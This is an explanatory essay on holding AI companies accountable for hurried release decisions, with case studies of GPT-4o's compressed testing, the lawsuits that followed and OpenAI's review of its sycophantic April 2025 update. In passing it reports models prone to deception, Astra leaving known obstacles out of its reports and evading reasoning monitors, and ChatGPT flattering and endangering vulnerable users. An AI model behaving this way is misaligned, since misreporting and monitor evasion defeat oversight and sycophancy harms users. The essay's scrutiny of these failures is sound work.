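# Accountability for AI release decisions made quickly and without prior outside review

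## What accountability means when no outsider can object first

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for release, whether to the public, to selected customers or to their own staff and systems. Accountability for these decisions concerns who can demand an explanation from the company afterwards, and what the company stands to lose if the explanation is poor.

Holding a company accountable for releasing a model is hardest when it made the decision quickly and privately. Suppose a company finishes a model while a rival prepares to launch its own, and within days the executives decide to release it. Users, regulators and independent experts learn of the decision only when it takes effect, so nobody outside the company can review the release early enough to change or stop it.

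OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, days before its rival Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nearly two months earlier, it had scrapped the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that model had scored poorly on tests of alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and was more prone to deception than earlier ones. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the cancellation but objected that a private company should not make that choice. The same objection applies to a decision to release. At most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke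 and colleagues, 2026).

### From training to release

Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have published safety frameworks that state which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, reports that the frameworks share elements such as a timetable for tests and the conditions under which a company would halt development. The companies write these rules themselves and apply them differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some treat a capability threshold as a point at which to stop, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, treat it as a point at which they need stronger safeguards.

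OpenAI's procedure gives a fair idea of the steps, which begin with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage in which staff train and test models in sandboxes, closed computing environments cut off from the live internet. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Only the company can halt work during the research stage, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety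 cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

Capability tests then measure what the model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for the capabilities the company tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In September 2026 the company judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could,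 with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI documents the tests in a Capabilities Report and the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and it uses both reports in deciding whether to deploy.

At OpenAI, executives have the decisive power to say no. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders who make these decisions must also worry about competitors. OpenAI's November 2026 account keeps both the advisory group and the board committee but describes their roles loosely. For example, the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations.

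A model's first users are often employees of the company that built it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside that company, whether or not it is ever released to the public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to define internally deployed models by the work they do, such as AI research or generating training data. Under this definition, a model already sold to the public still counts if it also helps build its successors. Internal use can hurt outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* described two incidents from July 2026 involving models that the public could not use, one of which ended in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to an airplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

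Yet Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public launches. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal procedures for it. The law has begun to address these decisions. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they have used a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a company should disclose about its internal deployments.

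A company can widen access in stages, for instance by starting with selected customers, and can still narrow or withdraw it later. At launch, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that can include unfavorable findings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi highlighted OpenAI's own findings that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Customers could consider those findings before buying, but they had no say in whether OpenAI released the model.

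In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements promising four outside assessors "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms give Apollo a right to publish, but not to stop a launch.

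### Explanation and consequence

Outsiders who cannot stop a release can still try to hold the company to account for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose everyday sense of the word, which is close to "good behavior", and it makes it possible to check whether accountability exists.

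The definition combines answerability and sanction. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. A sanction is a consequence that follows when the explanation is inadequate, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of a post. The political scientist Andreas Schedler made much the same distinction in 1999. He held that there is no accountability without some punishment for proven abuses (quoted in Fox 2022, *Accountability Keywords*), but allowed that a single act might count as accountability with one element missing. Others think answerability is enough, since having to explain oneself in public is already unpleasant. Bovens takes a middle position, that a sanction must be possible but need not follow. For Bovens, consequences can also include bad publicity and pressure from a third party to which the forum reports.

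Suppose a company skips a planned test of its coding agent, launches on a Friday, and learns the next week that the agent has deleted customers' files. It publishes a candid account of the error and apologizes. Nobody can demand the internal messages, no regulator can fine it, and the customers stay. The company has explained itself, but at the next deadline its executives will remember that they skipped a test and only had to explain and apologize.

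A penalty without an explanation is also incomplete. Fox's example is Richard Nixon, who resigned the US presidency under threat of impeachment, received a pardon from his successor and never had to answer for his conduct at a trial. A company that quietly settled a lawsuit would similarly leave the public without an explanation. Fox also suggests the term "accountability-washing" for penalties so weak that they legitimize the offense. One example would be a fine smaller than the profit from launching a month early.

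Accountability differs from both transparency and control. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what a company publishes. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and vetoes issued in advance, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve "control" for people who can intervene in time to change the outcome. An external review before launch, with the power to block it, would be control in this sense, while a lawsuit two years later is a form of accountability that cannot undo irreversible harm.

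Bovens wrote about the European Union's public bodies, whereas AI companies are private. Fox thinks this divide matters less than people suppose, because holding private firms publicly accountable often takes government regulation and mandatory standards. But it does affect who is entitled to demand an answer. A minister in a parliamentary system has to answer to parliament as part of the job. A company can ignore a journalist or an academic, and owes a regulator only what the law or a contract requires.

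It can also be hard to tell who should answer for a release. Bovens discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A model release passes through testers, safety advisers, executives and a board. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the whole organization liable. Bovens thinks it is fairer to judge each person by their own contribution, but that requires knowing what each person did. This is one reason for recent proposals that every release have a named decision owner.

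### Four instruments

Outsiders have four tools for holding a company accountable after it has acted, which become available at different times and reveal different facts.

A contemporaneous record is a document that decision-makers write as they decide, setting out the evidence, the objections, their reasons and who made the decision. It exists from the first day, although outsiders may see it years later or never. If nobody has altered it, it shows what the executives knew at the time and whether anyone told them to wait. Some duty to keep such records already exists. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards call for companies to record and review their assessments, and the European Code requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favor such records, concede that a record alone provides only answerability. They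 also say that logging an objection after the decision spoils the record. It then proves that managers heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

Post-hoc disclosure is information that a company publishes or reports once the decision has taken effect. It includes system cards published at or after launch and reports to regulators about models already in internal use. These can reveal test results, known weaknesses and the safeguards in place. The company chooses most of the contents, so disclosure is better evidence of what it admits than of what it left out. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures also create a record that others can use to check the company's later claims and practices. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

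An incident review, which investigates how a harmful or dangerous event came about, can uncover facts that nobody in the company knew, and so nobody recorded, at the time of release. It can trace a failure back through the software, the tests and how staff interpreted early signs. But it begins only after someone notices that something has gone wrong, so it misses a reckless release that happens to do no visible damage. Reviewers also need candor, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to say less. Fox describes this trade-off between punishment and learning, noting that efforts to reduce medical errors sometimes encourage people to admit honest mistakes without penalty.

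Enforcement, which covers lawsuits, regulators' penalties and court orders, usually comes last. It can also be the most powerful form of accountability, because a court can compel a company to hand over documents it would never have published and then impose a formal sanction. But the court can impose a sanction only if the company has broken a legal duty. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because it rests on detailed standards. Where no law or binding promise specifies how much testing a model needs, a judge has few standards to apply.

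The instruments can work together. Bovens observes that the body that exposes a fault need not be the one that punishes it. Audit offices, for example, report on waste, and parliaments put pressure on ministers. Similarly, an incident review might supply the facts for a lawsuit, and a record made at the time of the decision might establish what the executives knew. The instruments can also have an effect before anything goes wrong, because people who expect hard questions adjust their conduct. This is the main hope for restraining a hurried decision that no outsider can veto, and it depends on executives believing that they will face both the questions and the penalty.

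### When a decision counts as rushed

Taking only days over a release is weak evidence that a company rushed it, though critics often cite it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, responded in April 2025 to press reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. He said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Heidecke had an interest in saying so, but his point holds in principle, because software can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. A slow release can also be careless, if the model spent two months waiting for a marketing date while nobody examined a known problem.

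A better standard is to compare what the company did with what it had planned and what its own staff told it. This means asking which planned tests it dropped or cut short, which warnings it left unanswered, and which questions about the model's risks were still open when it released the model.

Dropped tests are the easiest to establish, because safety frameworks commonly say when testing should take place. If a company has promised to test the finished model and tests only an earlier version, an outsider can point to the gap without counting days. Ignored warnings are harder to judge. Executives may overrule a safety team for good reasons, but failing to answer its warning counts against them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic.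 Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on judging the decision and not its outcome, because judging by outcomes alone leads surgeons to keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. On this view, decision-makers can use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but they have no defense for ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

Open questions are even harder to judge, because every model is released with some. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments, and some developers defend early release as a way to learn from real use. An open question does not necessarily indicate haste if the decision-makers knew about it, recorded it and arranged for someone to monitor it, but it does suggest haste if a test already scheduled would have answered it.

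The weakness of this standard is that the company writes the plan, so a developer can meet it more easily by promising fewer tests. A developer can also change its promises. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI reserved the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, this time to toughen its practices. Anyone who wants to show that a release was rushed has to judge the company against the version in force on the day it decided to release, and find out whether anyone had changed that version with the launch in mind.

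## GPT-4o's shortened testing in 2024 and the lawsuits that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and staff ran the tests in a single week. Users and bereaved families have since sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that it rushed the release.

### One week in the spring of 2024

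The Washington Post first reported GPT-4o's shortened testing in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal also carried. Three people told the Post anonymously that some members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party in San Francisco. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." Testers then compressed their work into one week, despite complaints from employees.

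A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed that the tests took a week. He said that was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He said that in April he and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results looked alarming. The team had also held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

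The Post did not identify any test that OpenAI dropped or any alarming result that executives ignored, and the employees expected the model to pass. The evidence of haste is that leaders set the launch date first, and testers and advisers had to fit their work around it. Under the fallback plan, executives would still have held a launch if the model had failed its tests, but without releasing that model.

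Nine months after Held's promise, the Financial Times reported that testing periods had shrunk across OpenAI. The company used to allow months for safety tests and now allowed days, according to a summary in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and now sometimes had less than a week. Some researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. This charge is more serious than the one about speed, because automation may explain shorter tests but does not excuse weaker ones. When Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, asked about the report, an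 OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

### The cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot drew their son away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. They also blame the launch of GPT-4o, claiming that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

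On November 6, 2025, two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California. Four concerned people who had died, and three concerned people who said ChatGPT had caused them delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative," according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that the plaintiffs also allege Altman chose May 13, 2024, for the release after learning that Google planned to present its Gemini model on May 14.

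The two groups then asked for a single judge to manage all the California cases. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did a bank acting for the estate of a woman whose son, a ChatGPT user, had killed her. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases and suspended them until a trial judge took over. Until then, neither side could file motions about discovery or challenge the other's pleadings.

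By July the number of suits had grown to about two dozen. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the new judge the number could reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed another four suits in October. Nobody had reported a trial date or a judgment in the coordinated cases by early December 2026.

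The son who killed his mother also killed himself, and his estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the state court suit by the mother's estate was not grounds for dismissing the federal one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI had tested it properly.

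On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed to market ahead of safety and disregarding warnings from inside and outside the company. The case concerns ChatGPT in general and extends well beyond the GPT-4o launch. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community as a whole. The state also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable.

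Eight more state attorneys general filed their own suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, expected nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel. Florida has since asked for outside oversight of OpenAI, and California filed its own suit in November. No reported ruling addresses the merits of Florida's complaint.

### How a lawsuit reaches a release decision

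Plaintiffs begin a civil case by alleging facts that would entitle them to a remedy if true, and they do not have to prove those facts at this stage. For the hurried testing, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have relied heavily on the press. Both Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the Raines, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quote the remark about the launch party that appeared in the Post. Repeating the claim in dozens of lawsuits therefore adds no independent evidence for it.

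The lawyers also go further than the Post in the Carrier complaint, alleging that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The Post did not report that Altman had overruled anyone, or how long OpenAI had originally planned to test. Without knowing the original plan, readers cannot tell from the one-week figure alone whether OpenAI shortened its testing.

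OpenAI can respond with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiffs would have no legal claim even if everything they alleged were true. One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, since strict product liability does not cover services. In the California cases, OpenAI has called it a "software based service," according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told a federal court in October that ChatGPT is not a product. That court is hearing private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI again asked it to dismiss them on November 25.

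Earlier cases offer little guidance. A federal judge allowed design claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Even if OpenAI wins the argument about products, the plaintiffs could still claim negligence, which also applies to services.

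Claims that survive lead to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery could give the plaintiffs the original test plan, the messages in which executives chose May 13, the scorecard that went to the Safety Advisory Group and any request for more time. In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that for the first eight cases alone they would question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and collect terabytes of data.

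Discovery can also help with the problem of many hands. The Raines have sued ten unnamed employees who allegedly took part in decisions to bypass the testing rules, and ten unnamed investors who allegedly pushed for an early launch. The Raines plan to add the names once they learn them. The public may see little of what the lawyers find, because courts often issue protective orders to keep commercial documents confidential. If OpenAI's leaders never wrote down why they kept to the launch date, the lawyers will have to piece the reasons together from old messages and witnesses' memories.

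Experts then have to interpret the documents. Some might testify about what a careful developer would have tested in 2024, and others about whether the conversations contributed to a user's death. In California, either side can ask the judge to exclude an expert whose opinion is speculative, a request known as a Sargon challenge. The lawyers behind the petition consider such challenges "virtually inevitable." An opinion about what a longer test would have found is an obvious one to challenge, because nobody ran that test.

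Finally, the plaintiffs have to prove causation. The Raines allege that defects in GPT-4o's design were a "substantial factor" in their son Adam's death. To blame the shortened testing in particular, they need to show that with more time, OpenAI would have run a test that exposed the problem, that executives would then have fixed it or delayed the launch, and that this would have protected Adam. If any of these things would not have happened, the shortened testing did not cause his death, though it may have been careless.

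### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

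The referrals count in OpenAI's favor because they suggest that its safeguards worked at least some of the time. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT at least partly caused the harm, according to its filing, which PC Gamer quoted. ChatGPT's terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to Carrier Management (2025).

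Under California law, a user's own fault generally reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim. Misuse is a stronger defence if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that hard to argue here, because it had written rules for how the model should respond to people who talk about suicide, which suggests it expected such conversations.

### Would longer tests have found the harm?

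The tests that staff squeezed into a week covered catastrophic risks, not suicide. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Specialists checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a biological weapon had no reason to study how it would talk to a depressed teenager over several months. If OpenAI had given them until August, it might still have released the same chatbot. On the public evidence, this is the biggest weakness in the argument from haste.

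The Raines' lawyers argue that the deadline affected more than those tests. Five days before the launch, OpenAI issued its first Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. According to the Raines, the rush produced rules that contradicted each other. ChatGPT had to refuse requests about self-harm, but it also had to assume that users meant well and could not ask them to clarify their intent.

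In the same complaint, however, the lawyers also say OpenAI deliberately dropped its older rule of flatly refusing to discuss self-harm, to keep users engaged. If executives wanted that change, more weeks of testing might not have altered it. Plaintiffs may plead competing theories, but the first calls for evidence that staff ran out of time, while the second calls for evidence that leaders understood the risk and accepted it.

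The lawyers also criticize how OpenAI tested for self-harm. They infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, that the company had evaluated GPT-4o with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the self-harm instructions category in those tests, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several exchanges. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

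Unlike the catastrophic-risk tests, this evidence concerns the kind of harm that the family alleges. But it shows that OpenAI used the wrong test, not that it ran out of time, because even two months of single-prompt testing would not have covered longer conversations. To link the choice of test to the shortened schedule, the plaintiffs would need documents showing that staff had planned or proposed tests of longer conversations and dropped them because of the deadline.

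The Raines expect to present evidence that OpenAI's safety team opposed the release, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project. They also allege that Altman overruled employees who wanted more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Tech Policy Press. The objections would help their case most if they included a written warning about emotional dependence or flattery, because that would show OpenAI knew of a relevant danger before launch. Concerns about biological weapons, for example, would help little.

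The plaintiffs can also win without proving haste. Under strict product liability, a jury would ask whether GPT-4o was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Neither test depends on how long OpenAI spent on evaluation. Haste matters more to a negligence claim, where it is evidence that the company did not take reasonable care. It could also support the punitive damages the Raines are seeking, which California allows for conscious disregard of safety. Florida's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told consumers about safety, so the state does not have to prove that a missing test caused a particular death.

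The link to the launch is weaker still because Adam died eleven months after the release, and OpenAI had changed the product by then. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec and, according to the Raines, took self-harm off the list of forbidden topics. It updated GPT-4o again in April, and later withdrew and reviewed that update. OpenAI can argue that the tests of May 2024 had little to do with the chatbot people were using a year later. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI also decided to keep GPT-4o on the market, when it had far more information about how people used it. That decision may be easier to prove negligent than the hurried launch.

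### The delay so far

| Event | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | – |
| Adam Raine dies | April 11, 2025 | 11 months |
| His parents sue | August 26, 2025 | 15 months |
| Seven more plaintiffs or families sue | November 6, 2025 | almost 18 months |
| GPT-4o leaves the consumer app | February 13, 2026 | 21 months |
| Florida sues | June 1, 2026 | over 24 months |
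| First judgment on the merits | None reported by early December 2026 | over 30 months |

The Raines sued less than five months after their son's death, so most of the time between GPT-4o's release and their suit passed before the harm occurred. The courts have caused most of the delay since then. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app before any judge had considered whether it was defective.

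The day before the removal, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after GPT-4o allegedly drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medication. When her parents sued in October, an OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking but noted that the company had since discontinued the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Discontinuing GPT-4o does not release OpenAI from liability for harm the model had already caused. A court could still award damages or order safeguards for newer models, but a ruling would come too late to protect ChatGPT's users from GPT-4o.

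After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a child may be in distress, Carrier Management reported. These controls address the harm the family described, but they do not determine how much time OpenAI's testers get before the next launch.

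## OpenAI's review of its own April 2025 ChatGPT update

The courts have yet to rule on GPT-4o's original launch, but OpenAI has explained why it released a later update to the model despite doubts among its own testers. The update, released in April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published its explanation voluntarily, a week after the release.

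### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected users to notice little change. In a release note quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, OpenAI promised better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds."

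Users noticed at once. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), recounts that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

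By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. All users had the older model by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

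OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and listed some fixes, but it did not mention the testers' doubts or explain how it had decided to launch. The programmer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin." OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. In a blog post with the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared that account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

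### How approval turned into flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether it follows the Model Spec. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

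The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a user proposes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid reply scores higher if only the primary signal counts, but if user approval makes up 40 percent of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. Over many rounds of training, the model learns to flatter.

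OpenAI did not disclose the actual weights. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the company trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o could too easily get high scores from it. OpenAI called its own explanation of the cause an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

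### The decision to launch

OpenAI described four kinds of checks that it ran before releasing an update:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as math and coding, as well as personality.
- "Vibe checks," in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. Staff also tested answers about suicide and health.
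- A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, but some staff who talked to it said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

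OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it based only on testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, but wrote in its review that this "was the wrong call."

Those signals were weaker evidence than they looked because the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a test because of the flattery. The staff who talked to the model were better placed to notice the problem, but OpenAI overruled them.

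Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings, and that models often seem a little odd. A company that held back every such model would release very little.

But OpenAI could also have waited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was already under way, and after the rollback the company decided it had to speed this work up. Releasing the update before a test was ready is the best evidence that OpenAI acted hastily, since its account mentions neither a deadline nor a dropped test. OpenAI has not said whether anyone proposed waiting for a test.

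### What the account reveals and omits

OpenAI's account is unusually frank about why the company launched the update. It sets out the options, the testers' warning, the evidence in favor of launching, and why the company gave that evidence more weight. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit might need years of discovery to establish as much. Lambert expected people to cite the account as one of the best summaries of how AI companies make such decisions.

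OpenAI wrote the review after the backlash, when the testers' doubts looked wiser than they had before the launch, and quoted no document from the time of the decision. It used "we" throughout the review and did not identify who approved the update. It also did not say how many testers objected, whether anyone answered them, or how large an advantage the update had in the A/B tests.

The four former US government technologists who wrote the Georgetown brief raised several of these points in July 2025. They asked who was accountable for authorizing the release, how well a model had to perform before OpenAI would deploy it, and what internal reports of sycophantic behavior existed. They also asked how OpenAI had told users that their conversations with the faulty model raised safety concerns.

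In November 2025, The New York Times reported some details missing from OpenAI's review, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, which staff called HH. They do not say who made the final decision. Four employees told them that users in the A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had said that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", but had not mentioned this effect on daily use.

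The omission matters because return visits are commercially valuable, so the company may have been weighing its testers' doubts against growth as well as user satisfaction. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Lambert wrote, months before the Times investigation, that the people who train models' behavior at leading companies were not thinking about retention. That may be true even if product managers chose between finished versions partly by how often users came back.

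The two accounts also differ on whether staff had warned about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but never formally reported it.

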